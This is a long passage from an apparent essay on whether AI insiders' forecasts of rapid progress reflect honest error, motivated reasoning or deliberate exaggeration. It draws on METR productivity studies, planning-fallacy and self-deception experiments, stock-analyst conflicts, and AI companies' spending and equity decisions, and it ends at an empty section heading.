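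In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing people and tasks, deliberately tilted towards large effects, which brought the estimate to 20%. TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty in these numbers, but if the difference between tasks is real, developers have some idea of where AI helps them most.

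METR has since tried a design in which participants don't choose their tasks. In the pilot behind *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain over the older model, but the pilot used only one task and didn't compare either group with people working without AI.

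Much of the evidence on this subject is still self-reported uplift, or how much more productive people say AI makes them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may be using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses it to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week might count that as a week saved, even if the dashboard wasn't worth a week of work.

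A count of hours saved can mislead in the same way. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its staff working with a coding agent and estimated time savings ranging from about 1.5 to 13 times. The author treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's first trial, which was running in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so both results can be correct, but the trial is a good reason to be wary of the 1.3 estimate.

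METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the trial to correct a common exaggeration, or they may have overcorrected; METR weakly favours the first explanation. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The survey has obvious weaknesses, because METR recruited largely through its own networks and public listings, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. But METR defined its questions far more carefully than the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

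### Who joins and who stays

If optimists are more likely to join AI companies, the average forecast there can be too early even when everyone has made an honest estimate. Suppose a technology is really 10 years away, and researchers' estimates are spread evenly between 5 and 15 years, so their average is right. If only those who expect the technology within 7 years join companies to build it, the average estimate inside those companies is 6 years.

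Departures can keep insiders' forecasts too optimistic. Suppose each disappointing year persuades some insiders that the goal is further away, and they move to other work while new optimists replace them. The average forecast inside the companies can then stay at six years for a decade, because it no longer includes the people who rightly changed their minds.

The evidence that people who expect more from AI are more likely to work on building it is mostly indirect. METR's follow-up trial found selection in the opposite direction, as developers who expected the most from AI tended to stay out of a study that would have barred them from using it on half their tasks. It is plausible that people who expect little from AI are equally reluctant to spend a career building it. In METR's survey, people at startups and heavier users of AI reported larger gains, but they may really have gained more.

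Selection doesn't prove that the group is wrong, either. If the technology had been six years away, the same hiring would have brought together the people with the best estimates. Some selection also works the other way, since a researcher who expects fast progress may find it frightening and refuse to work on AI.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Many of the results that AI researchers see come from tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests or solving a maths problem with a known answer. Work that people have to judge is slower and more expensive to score, so it plays a smaller part in benchmarks. A researcher who mostly sees benchmark results may therefore overestimate what models can do elsewhere.

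METR gave an AI agent a small set of tasks from its 2025 trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) recounts that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Software maintainers also want documentation, consistent style and new tests for added code, which agents of that time typically didn't provide. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. That looks better than the earlier result, although the tasks were different.

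Experiments on people show a similar contrast. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a very basic web server, with automatic tests to check whether it worked. AI made them 56% faster. METR's trial used real tasks in projects averaging more than a million lines of code, and AI made people slower. The first result was a poor predictor of the second, even though the AI tools in METR's trial were newer.

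The newest models still have this problem. Hong (2026) reports on a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Success also varies within AI research. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. If Lambert is right, researchers who extrapolate from their engineering work are making the same mistake.

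The error in a forecast based on tidy tasks depends on whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is stable. Suppose the longest messy tasks a model can handle are one-eighth as long as the longest tidy ones. If both lengths double every four months, messy work stays three doublings, or one year, behind, so the forecast will be a year too early. But if the length of messy tasks doubles only every eight months, the gap grows from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64 in two years, and the forecast gets steadily worse.

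Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is in fact growing, relying mainly on data from inside OpenAI and Google. He thinks benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks because their results have to be scored mechanically. He also calls the forecasters honest and competent, and says they had to build their models before anyone had real-world data. If he is right, their forecasts of rapid progress are a good example of sincere error.

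### When experts are too slow

Experts can also predict too little progress, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a model's time horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 in a year, which is three doublings. Someone who expects steady additions will predict another 14 hours next year, for a total of 30, but three more doublings would make it 128. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias, and people can make it without having an opinion about AI.

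In a 2021 article in the journal PNAS, Meng and co-authors compared experts' past cost forecasts for several energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple models that extend past cost trends, based either on time or on how much of the technology has been installed. The models did better than the experts overall, but nearly all the forecasts underestimated progress. The researchers suggest that policy and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't reflect.

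The result gives some support to extending trend lines, as Favaro and Clark did with time horizons, over relying on a feel for the obstacles. Solar panels are an imperfect analogy for AI because a cheaper panel does the same job as an expensive one, while AI forecasters are usually trying to predict when a machine will do something no machine has done before.

Specialists in AI have also been too cautious, and outside forecasters have often underestimated scores on AI benchmarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected the rate of model improvement at Anthropic to have increased substantially. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected it to be 1.15 to 1.3 times an earlier rate. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that it was roughly 2 times the earlier rate, with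 a range of about 1.3 to 3, so the top of Greenblatt's range may still be right. METR's surprise makes it a little more plausible that its staff had overcorrected in the survey, although the survey asked about their own work, not Anthropic's models.

People may overestimate how long someone else's project will take. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish an assignment, and the observers overestimated the time, even though they made more use of the students' past experience than the students did. An outsider who doubts an AI company's schedule avoids the planning fallacy but may make the opposite mistake of expecting the work to take longer than it will.

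### Choosing a reference class

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a procedure. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, following Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes three steps. The forecaster collects a sample of similar projects, works out how their results were distributed (for example, how many ran over and by how much), and compares the new project with that distribution. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has applied a simpler version by comparing predicted with actual costs across many of them.

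In Buehler's sample of thesis students, fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted, and the average delay was about 22 days. If a new student expects to finish in 34 days, a forecaster would therefore start from about 56 days and adjust that only for a good reason. Having a clear plan isn't a good reason, because the students who finished late had plans too.

The essay *Planning Fallacy* strongly recommends the outside view, but only for projects broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. Theses easily meet this condition. The automation of AI research doesn't belong to any such class, and forecasters who look for the closest comparison can choose among technologies with very different histories.

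Nuclear fission developed quickly. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists in Chicago produced a controlled chain reaction four years later, and a Soviet reactor was supplying electricity to a grid by mid-1954. Fusion has developed much more slowly. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station sells electricity from fusion. Solar power had no single breakthrough, but the price of panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, and experts repeatedly underestimated how fast it would fall.

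A forecaster who compares AI to fission will take insiders' short timelines seriously. One who compares it to fusion will expect predicted dates to keep slipping, and one who compares it to solar power will distrust sceptical experts. AI resembles solar power in that companies sell each generation of the product and use the money to build the next. It resembles fusion in that the final goal may depend on unsolved problems. It would resemble fission if a system that can improve its successor set off a self-sustaining process, like a chain reaction.

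The method doesn't specify which of these classes to use, and hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. In 1955 fission was the natural reference class for fusion. Both were nuclear, many of the same institutions worked on them, and fission had gone from discovery to a working power station in under sixteen years. The United States had also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so physicists knew fusion could release energy on a large scale. A careful forecaster who took the outside view could easily have agreed with Bhabha.

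Using several reference classes at once helps less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders' predicted dates prove right 80% of the time for technologies like fission, 5% for those like fusion and 70% for those like solar power. Equal weights give a 52% chance that the predicted date for AI is right. If fusion gets two-thirds of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the chance is 28%. The forecaster chooses the weights by judging how closely AI resembles each technology, which is the kind of judgement the outside view was supposed to replace.

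Buehler and colleagues suggest that people neglect the past partly because it is hard to decide which past experiences are "similar". Reference classes are more useful for smaller questions. An AI company has set itself many deadlines for models, products and internal tools, and its record on those deadlines is a much closer match for the next one than the history of nuclear power.

### How honest error behaves

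If an error is honest, it should persist when the forecaster has nothing to gain from it. The economists in METR's trial had no AI product to sell and could earn money by being accurate, yet they still predicted a large time saving. The students who knew that researchers would check their predictions were as optimistic as those who didn't. But in at least one experiment, the planning fallacy disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously, so some of the optimism that psychologists have measured may be an attempt to impress other people.

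Honest error should also shrink when feedback is quick and clear. The developers in METR's study regularly saw how long their tasks took and predicted that fairly well, but they had no such feedback on the effect of AI and got its direction wrong. People don't always use the feedback they have, though. In a class survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet most people in the experiments still made optimistic predictions.

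People's predictions became less optimistic when they had to connect their record to the task in front of them. Buehler and colleagues gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour and could be finished at any time within one or two weeks. Students who made their predictions unprompted were 1.3 days too optimistic on average, and those who first recalled similar assignments were still 1.0 day too optimistic. A third group recalled similar assignments and also described how they might end up finishing the new one at their usual time, and their average bias was 0.1 days. Individual predictions missed by about two days in all three groups, but the third group's were as likely to be too late as too early.

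AI researchers learn within weeks whether a change to a model improved its test scores, but they haven't yet had any feedback on when AI will fully automate their jobs. If their errors are honest, they should be much better calibrated about next month's results than about 2028, and they should give colleagues the same forecast for 2028 that they give the public. Someone who knowingly exaggerates might also be accurate about next month, since others would soon discover a false claim, but would have no reason to exaggerate to a trusted colleague.

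## How do interests shape what people sincerely believe?

An insider who gives trusted colleagues the same forecast they give the public isn't lying, but may believe it partly because they want it to be true. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how this can happen to people who think they are being objective.

On her account, people try to justify the conclusion they want and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade an impartial observer. The bias enters when they search their memory for evidence. Someone who wants to succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures, then reason sensibly from that selection. People don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

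Suppose an engineer with shares in an AI company is estimating when AI will be able to do her job. She remembers the night a model fixed a fault that her team had been unable to fix for a month, and forgets several afternoons she spent correcting the model's mistakes. Everything she remembers is true, so a colleague who checked her argument would find no false statement in it.

### Uneven scrutiny

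People look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda gave participants an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious.

Kunda and a colleague later had people read about a study that found caffeine either worsened or slowed a serious disease. Readers whose own habits made the result unwelcome listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated all of the methods as a little less sound. But they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones.

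In a 1979 experiment on capital punishment that Kunda describes, participants who had read only one study moved towards its conclusion, even if they had started on the other side. The two sides diverged once the experimenters gave them criticisms of the studies. People seem to accept evidence they dislike when they have no objection ready. AI enthusiasts and critics both have plenty of objections to benchmarks. Interests should therefore distort a forecast for 2028 more than a report of last week's test score, because the forecast depends on many more assumptions that a reader could reasonably dispute.

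A wish to be accurate can reduce these biases if it comes early enough. Kunda cites experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people thought more carefully if they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only when they learned this before seeing the evidence. An executive who first faces hard questions after announcing a forecast may therefore get little benefit from them.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that an interest caused a belief. In a 1965 study, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read it. The same problem arises with AI companies, because optimists may be more likely to join them. Researchers can separate the effect of a motive from the effect of earlier beliefs by assigning the motive at random, so that people with and without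 the motive start with the same information and beliefs on average.

### Persuading oneself first

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) proposes that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. People who believe what they are saying show none of the signs of a conscious lie. They avoid the mental strain of keeping track of both the truth and a lie, and they may face less retaliation if someone discovers the deception. If this is right, an executive who spends much of the year raising money will tend to believe the pitch, and investors won't detect the exaggeration by watching for signs of dishonesty.

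Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) by giving 288 people an intelligence test and comparing each person's score with those of three others. They told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. The other half did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment rule that made an honest answer the best strategy.

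Participants estimated their chance of placing in the top two of a group of four, so accurate answers would average about 50%. Those who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. Even the others were about 8 points overconfident, and the prospect of promoting themselves added another 4. The gap between the groups was barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if one participant who answered 5% is left out. A repeat with 400 people found a larger and statistically stronger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

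The researchers then tested whether overconfidence helped candidates persuade the interviewers. Before the interviews, each candidate got a hint about their result that was right three times in four. Luck therefore made some candidates more confident than others who had done equally well. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of a candidate's chances by about 0.3 points. Roughly half of this effect came from the number the candidate announced, and the rest from the candidate's manner.

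Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people became more overconfident when they expected to persuade others, and that this overconfidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about their own performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news.

### Debaters who argue a random side

Students trying to convince others of their own intelligence may be a poor guide to professionals with years of practice. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele therefore studied 473 debaters at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. Just before speaking, the debaters judged how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a debate on free movement in the European Union, one statement was that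 more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in themselves.

Before they were assigned sides, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. Fifteen minutes after the assignment, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side had the better case. Nobody had received any outside information, so the assignment must have caused the gap. After an hour of listening to the opposition, the groups were still about 5 points apart on the facts and 8 on which side had the better case.

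At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50 and found no clear reduction in bias. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about the strength of their case. The competitions' adjudicators predicted the effect, so knowing about it is apparently not enough to prevent it. The bias arose partly because debaters worked harder to find arguments for their own side, then didn't allow for that when they judged the evidence. A researcher who spends every day looking for ways to automate AI research could make the same mistake without thinking about money.

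The 7-point gap is between people with opposite motives, so each side moved about 3.5 points from the middle. If Clark's 60% were inflated by that much, he would have said 56% or 57% without the bias. Insiders' motives are far stronger than a debater's and last for years, and nobody knows how much the extra strength or duration would add. Earlier laboratory studies found effects nearly five times as large on average, though Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that some of the difference arises because researchers tend to publish striking results and choose especially divisive topics.

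In one of those laboratory studies, from 1995, pairs of people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who knew which side they would take before they read the evidence disagreed more about what settlement was fair than those who found out afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large. Like Tetlock's experiments, this suggests that much of a motive's effect occurs while people are taking in the evidence. Most insiders already have their jobs and shares when they first see the results on which they base their forecasts.

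### Delusion and deliberate misrepresentation

Large construction projects show how hard it is to tell biased belief from lying. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo divide the causes of bad forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. Delusion includes sincere errors such as the planning fallacy, while deception means that promoters knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved. Motivated reasoning fits neither category well, because it is sincere but arises from the same incentives that lead to deception.

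Much of the Sydney Opera House's cost overrun, a famous example of the planning fallacy, was probably deliberate. The state premier, Joe Cahill, wanted construction to get so far before an election that no successor could stop it. The architect's son said the published budget was, for political reasons, an eighth of the real one, which would make the true overrun about 100% instead of 1,400%.

To judge which explanation is likelier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues ask whether forecasters' incentives favour accuracy and whether they get frequent, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both and make relatively few errors, while people forecasting for one-off concert halls have neither. Entrepreneurs who own most of their company have good incentives but poor feedback, so their errors come mostly from delusion. A third of them think success is certain, though more than 80% of such ventures fail.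 Video-game companies get plenty of feedback about release dates and still announce dates they miss, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute to a wish to pre-empt sales of rival games.

Their best evidence for deception comes from comparing railways with roads. Rail projects usually compete for grants from a limited national budget, while roads typically get their money from a block grant. Rail costs overrun by about twice as much as road costs. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Planners also build roads more often and so learn more from them, which could explain part of the difference in overruns but can't easily explain why people admitted to slanting the rail forecasts.

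AI companies get quick feedback only on short-term forecasts, and the incentives depend on who is making the forecast. A founder who keeps all their shares for ten years resembles an entrepreneur, who loses money by being wrong. One who sells shares next year at a price based on the forecast is more like a railway promoter.

A listener can sometimes correct a biased forecast without knowing whether the bias comes from optimism or dishonesty. The UK's Department for Transport adds a standard allowance to promoters' cost estimates, based on how far similar projects overran. If it will accept a 50% chance that the project still overruns, it adds 15% for a road and 40% for a railway. The allowance corrects for both optimism and dishonesty, so no official has to accuse anyone. Predictions about automated AI research can't be adjusted this way because there is no comparable record.

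### What stock analysts show

Researchers can measure bias in stock analysts' recommendations without knowing what the analysts privately believe. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called an underwriter manages the sale. The underwriter's analysts may then recommend the shares, and so may analysts at firms that earned nothing from the sale. Both groups can study much the same public information, so a consistent difference between their recommendations may reflect their incentives.

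Michaely and Womack found in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated brokers. The gap appeared before, during and after the recommendation. Investors didn't fully allow for the bias, even though they could find out which bank had managed the share sale.

Lin and McNichols compared statements from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. They found no significant difference in forecasts of near-term earnings, which a company's accounts soon confirm or refute, but they did find differences in growth forecasts and investment recommendations. If AI insiders behave the same way, they will agree with well-informed outsiders about next quarter's models and disagree about the end of the decade. A good record on short-term forecasts would then be weak evidence that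 an insider's long-term forecasts are unbiased.

One weakness of the comparison is that a company may choose a bank as its underwriter because the bank's analysts already like the shares, perhaps for honest reasons. One remedy is to compare how quickly affiliated and unaffiliated analysts change their minds after bad news. The company's choice can explain why affiliated analysts start out more optimistic, but it explains less well why they would be slower to change their minds.

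Michaely and Womack found that shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than shares recommended by other analysts. *Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that their praise carried good inside information that companies couldn't easily state themselves, because securities law made companies liable for what they said when selling shares. AI insiders might likewise use a bold public prediction to hint at results they can't disclose. But if the underwriters' analysts had such good information, the shares they recommended should have done at least as well as other analysts' picks.

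### Which way do the incentives in AI point?

Critics usually assume that AI companies gain from making progress sound fast. Several incentives do work that way, but others reward understatement.

| Incentive | What it rewards | Statements most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Speed | What future models will do and earn |
| Selling shares | Speed | Growth over the next few years |
| Recruitment | Speed | How soon the work will matter |
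| Status | Speed | Dates for AGI or superintelligence |
| Safety thresholds | Understatement | What the present model can do |
| Regulation | Understatement | Dangers in the near future |
| Liability | Understatement | Risks the company already knows about |

Safety thresholds are levels of capability at which a company has said it will take stricter precautions. Declaring that a model has reached one can delay the model's release or raise its cost. Calling a product dangerous can also expose a company to liability, because plaintiffs may quote the statement in court.

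Companies are rewarded for claiming rapid progress mostly when they talk about future models, and for understating capabilities mostly when they describe current ones. A company could therefore benefit from saying both that its models will soon transform the world and that its latest one falls just short of a safety threshold. A listener who assumes that companies always exaggerate would take the latest model to be less capable than the company says, even though the company has a reason to understate its capabilities.

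Incentives also differ within a company. A sales executive needs customers this year, while a lawyer would prefer no predictions at all. Researchers who work on AI's dangers have less money at stake in rapid progress, but their field attracts more grants and attention if the danger seems close.

### The charge that predictions are marketing

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that predicting AGI soon brings in more funding than predicting it later. Secrecy made her more suspicious. If an organisation expects AGI soon but says it can't reveal its reasons because they would help others build it, nobody can disprove the claim.

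In *Promises are cheap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, responds to predictions that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, made to the *Financial Times*. He thinks executives have learned that they face no penalty for making such promises, and he attributes Tesla's share price, at nearly 400 times earnings, to Elon Musk's skill at hype. He wants newspapers to report a speaker's conflicts of interest and past predictions, and to ask independent experts more often.

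The charge is stronger if it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Investors give more money to founders who promise more. Founders who keep making the promise come to believe it, and their belief makes them more persuasive to the next investor. If founders face few consequences when a predicted date passes without the promised result, nothing in this cycle corrects the error. The experiments support the steps about belief and persuasion, but they don't show how much investors reward short timelines.

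Defenders reply that many insiders predict danger as well as progress, and that warnings invite regulation. A company that only wanted money could promise medicines and profits without mentioning the risk of catastrophe. Critics can answer that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival. Both effects are possible, so the defenders' argument is stronger when the rules a company supports would clearly hurt the company.

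Defenders can also point out that someone who only wanted to create excitement would do better to leave out dates, as Wang did. This counts in favour of Clark and of OpenAI's March 2028 goal, but careful wording can make a date much safer. Readers remember the year whether a prediction says "could" or "will", but only "will" can clearly turn out false. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while its blog post on the submission said they "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027.

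Both replies work best against the claim that insiders knowingly exaggerate. They do little to rule out motivated reasoning, because someone whose interests have shaped a sincere belief will also give dates and warn about the dangers.

The same reasoning applies to critics. Marcus has a newsletter and a reputation for scepticism, and he would be embarrassed if the predictions he mocks came true. Schwardmann and colleagues used the debates' adjudicators as a neutral benchmark and found that debaters persuaded themselves equally whether they argued for or against a motion. A writer who argues every week that AI is overrated is in much the same position as a founder who argues the opposite. Readers can have interests too. A lawyer who reads that AI will soon replace lawyers has as much reason to look for flaws in the claim as the heavy coffee drinkers had in Kunda's experiment.

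### Comparisons that would show bias in AI forecasts

METR's first productivity trial includes a small comparison like the ones researchers made with stock analysts. The machine-learning specialists, some of whom had a stake in AI's success, were no more optimistic than the economists, so the comparison shows no sign that interests raised their forecasts. But the forecasts were about the tools of early 2025, and Lin and McNichols's results suggest that bias is more likely to appear in longer-term forecasts.

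To measure how owning shares in an AI company affects people's forecasts, researchers would need many people, some with shares and some without, to forecast the same event at the same time. Insiders' public predictions are badly suited to this because they concern different events, and some lack a clear definition or date. The forecasters would also need similar information, so independent evaluators who have tested an unreleased model would make a better comparison group than professors who have only read about it.

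Researchers could also follow the same people over time. If insiders' forecasts became more cautious soon after they sold their shares, while those of colleagues who kept theirs did not, that would suggest bias. But people may sell because they have already changed their minds, so researchers would need to check which came first. A simpler check is whether insiders bring their predicted dates forward after a good result more readily than they push them back after a bad one of similar size. Comparing a company's public statements with its private estimates, as is possible for Anthropic's figures on its own speed-up, tests candour more than bias, because someone who sincerely held a biased belief would give the same figure in both places.

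None of these comparisons would be as clean as random assignment, and researchers can't randomly assign people shares in OpenAI. But a company could run a small version of the intelligence-test experiment. Before a new model's test results came in, it could tell a random half of a research team that they would be presenting the model to investors, then ask the whole team to forecast the scores privately, with a prize for accuracy. If the presenters' forecasts were higher on average, the company would know how many points expecting to pitch the model had added. Within weeks, it would also know which half's forecasts had been closer.

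## Do insiders act as if they believe their predictions?

Nobody has published an experiment of that kind, but insiders regularly make choices that would leave them worse off if their predictions were false. Economists have used similar choices to work out what chief executives believe about their own companies.

### The stock-option test

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) studied the personal portfolios of chief executives at some of America's largest companies. Many held stock options, which give the owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price until an expiry date. If the fixed price is $50 and the shares trade at $70, the owner can use the option and gain $20 a share at once. Such an option is 40% "in the money". Most chief executives would be wise to take the gain, because their salary and reputation already depend on the company, and they can't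 sell the options or bet against the shares to protect themselves.

Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they persistently kept their personal exposure to their own company's risk when they could have reduced it. A common version of the test counts chief executives as overconfident if they still hold options at least 40% in the money in the last year before expiry.

Keeping the options is good evidence that an executive's public praise for the company is sincere, because one who privately expected the shares to fall would sell. It is not evidence that the executive is right, and Malmendier and Tate treat it as a sign of error. They found that executives who kept their options did no better on average than if they had cashed in and bought a stock-market index fund, which suggests they weren't acting on good news that the public hadn't heard.

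The test is harder to apply to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private for most of their existence, so staff could usually sell shares only when the company arranged it. CNBC reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had let current and former staff sell up to $10.3 billion of shares, and they sold $6.6 billion. Leaving more than a third of the allowance unused suggests confidence in the company, though someone can expect the share price to rise without expecting superintelligence.

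According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares when the company went public, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $74. This is weak evidence of doubt, because each sale is only about 0.02% of the company. A founder who owned 1% would be selling one-fiftieth of their holding, and Malmendier and Tate would expect any sensible person to sell at least that much. Keeping the rest isn't strong evidence of belief either, because someone with $250 million in cash can afford to risk their remaining shares. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually.

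An engineer whose shares are most of her savings takes a much bigger personal risk by keeping them than a wealthy executive does, so her decision is better evidence of what she believes. But US law requires a listed company's directors and senior officers, not its engineers, to report their trades within two business days, so the public will mostly see the less informative decisions.

Malmendier and Tate's theory also predicts that overconfident chief executives will be reluctant to fund projects by selling new shares, because they think investors undervalue their company. AI companies have instead sold enormous amounts of stock. This is weak evidence against overconfidence, though, because a chief executive who thought the shares were undervalued might still sell them to avoid falling behind a rival.

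### Spending on computing power

As of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and the buildings and equipment to supply it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace. (*The Wall Street Journal* counted $475 billion of agreements over the next decade, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. The two totals evidently include different things, but the *Journal* found that Anthropic can't cancel most of what it counted.)

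The sum shows that Anthropic expects to grow, but a manager who didn't believe in superintelligence, and expected AI to remain a useful office tool with many more customers, could sign the same contracts. About half of the money is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about 55% from its third-quarter pace to match that, ignoring its other costs. It rose by 47% between the second quarter and the third.

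Most of the money at risk also belongs to other people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Some of the companies that supply its computing power have also invested in it. If the forecasts behind these contracts prove wrong, shareholders and suppliers will bear most of the loss, so the spending is weaker evidence of the founders' beliefs than the same bet with their own savings would be.

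Sceptics sometimes argue that AI companies would spend more if their leaders really expected a transformation within a few years. Amodei told Patel on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that he expected what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, probably within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei replied that a company has to order computing power long before it knows what its revenue will be. He said that if he bought enough to serve a trillion dollars of annual revenue and only $800 billion arrived, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He was also much less sure how fast customers would adopt the technology than how fast it would improve.

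An invented example shows why the reply makes sense. Suppose next year's demand will be either $100 billion or $40 billion. Enough computing power to meet the higher demand costs $80 billion, and enough to meet the lower demand costs $30 billion.

- A large order earns $20 billion if demand is high and loses $40 billion if it is low.
- A small order earns $10 billion either way.

If p is the probability of high demand, the large order is better on average only when 20p − 40(1 − p) > 10, so p must exceed 83%. A chief executive who was 75% sure of high demand would place the small order, and one who feared bankruptcy would set the threshold above 83%. Anthropic's restraint is therefore equally compatible with a sincere belief in rapid progress and with believing much less than Amodei says, so a listener can learn little from it.

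### Giving up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told *The New York Times* that he had been prepared to give up about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry and he kept the shares, but he didn't know this would happen when he refused.

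Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, weeks before it filed to go public, and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, meaning he didn't yet own the shares the company had promised him.

It is very hard to explain either decision as an attempt to make money from hype. Both men kept warning about AI after they no longer had an employer's product to promote. Kokotajlo now leads a forecasting organisation that gets more attention when dangerous AI seems close, but he could hardly have counted on that when he refused to sign.

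The equity they risked is still imperfect evidence about timelines. Someone who thinks OpenAI will soon own the most valuable technology in history expects to lose more by giving up its shares than someone who thinks the shares are overpriced. But someone who expects a catastrophe may not care much about being rich in ten years. The refusal to sign shows most directly that Kokotajlo wanted to criticise OpenAI, and he might have wanted to do so even if he had expected AGI in 2045. His stated reason connects the decision to his forecast, but others have to take that connection partly on trust.

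These are also the decisions of two people among thousands. Most of their colleagues stayed, but the jobs pay well, so people would have reason to stay whether they believed the predictions, doubted them or were exaggerating.

### Pauses and a call to slow down

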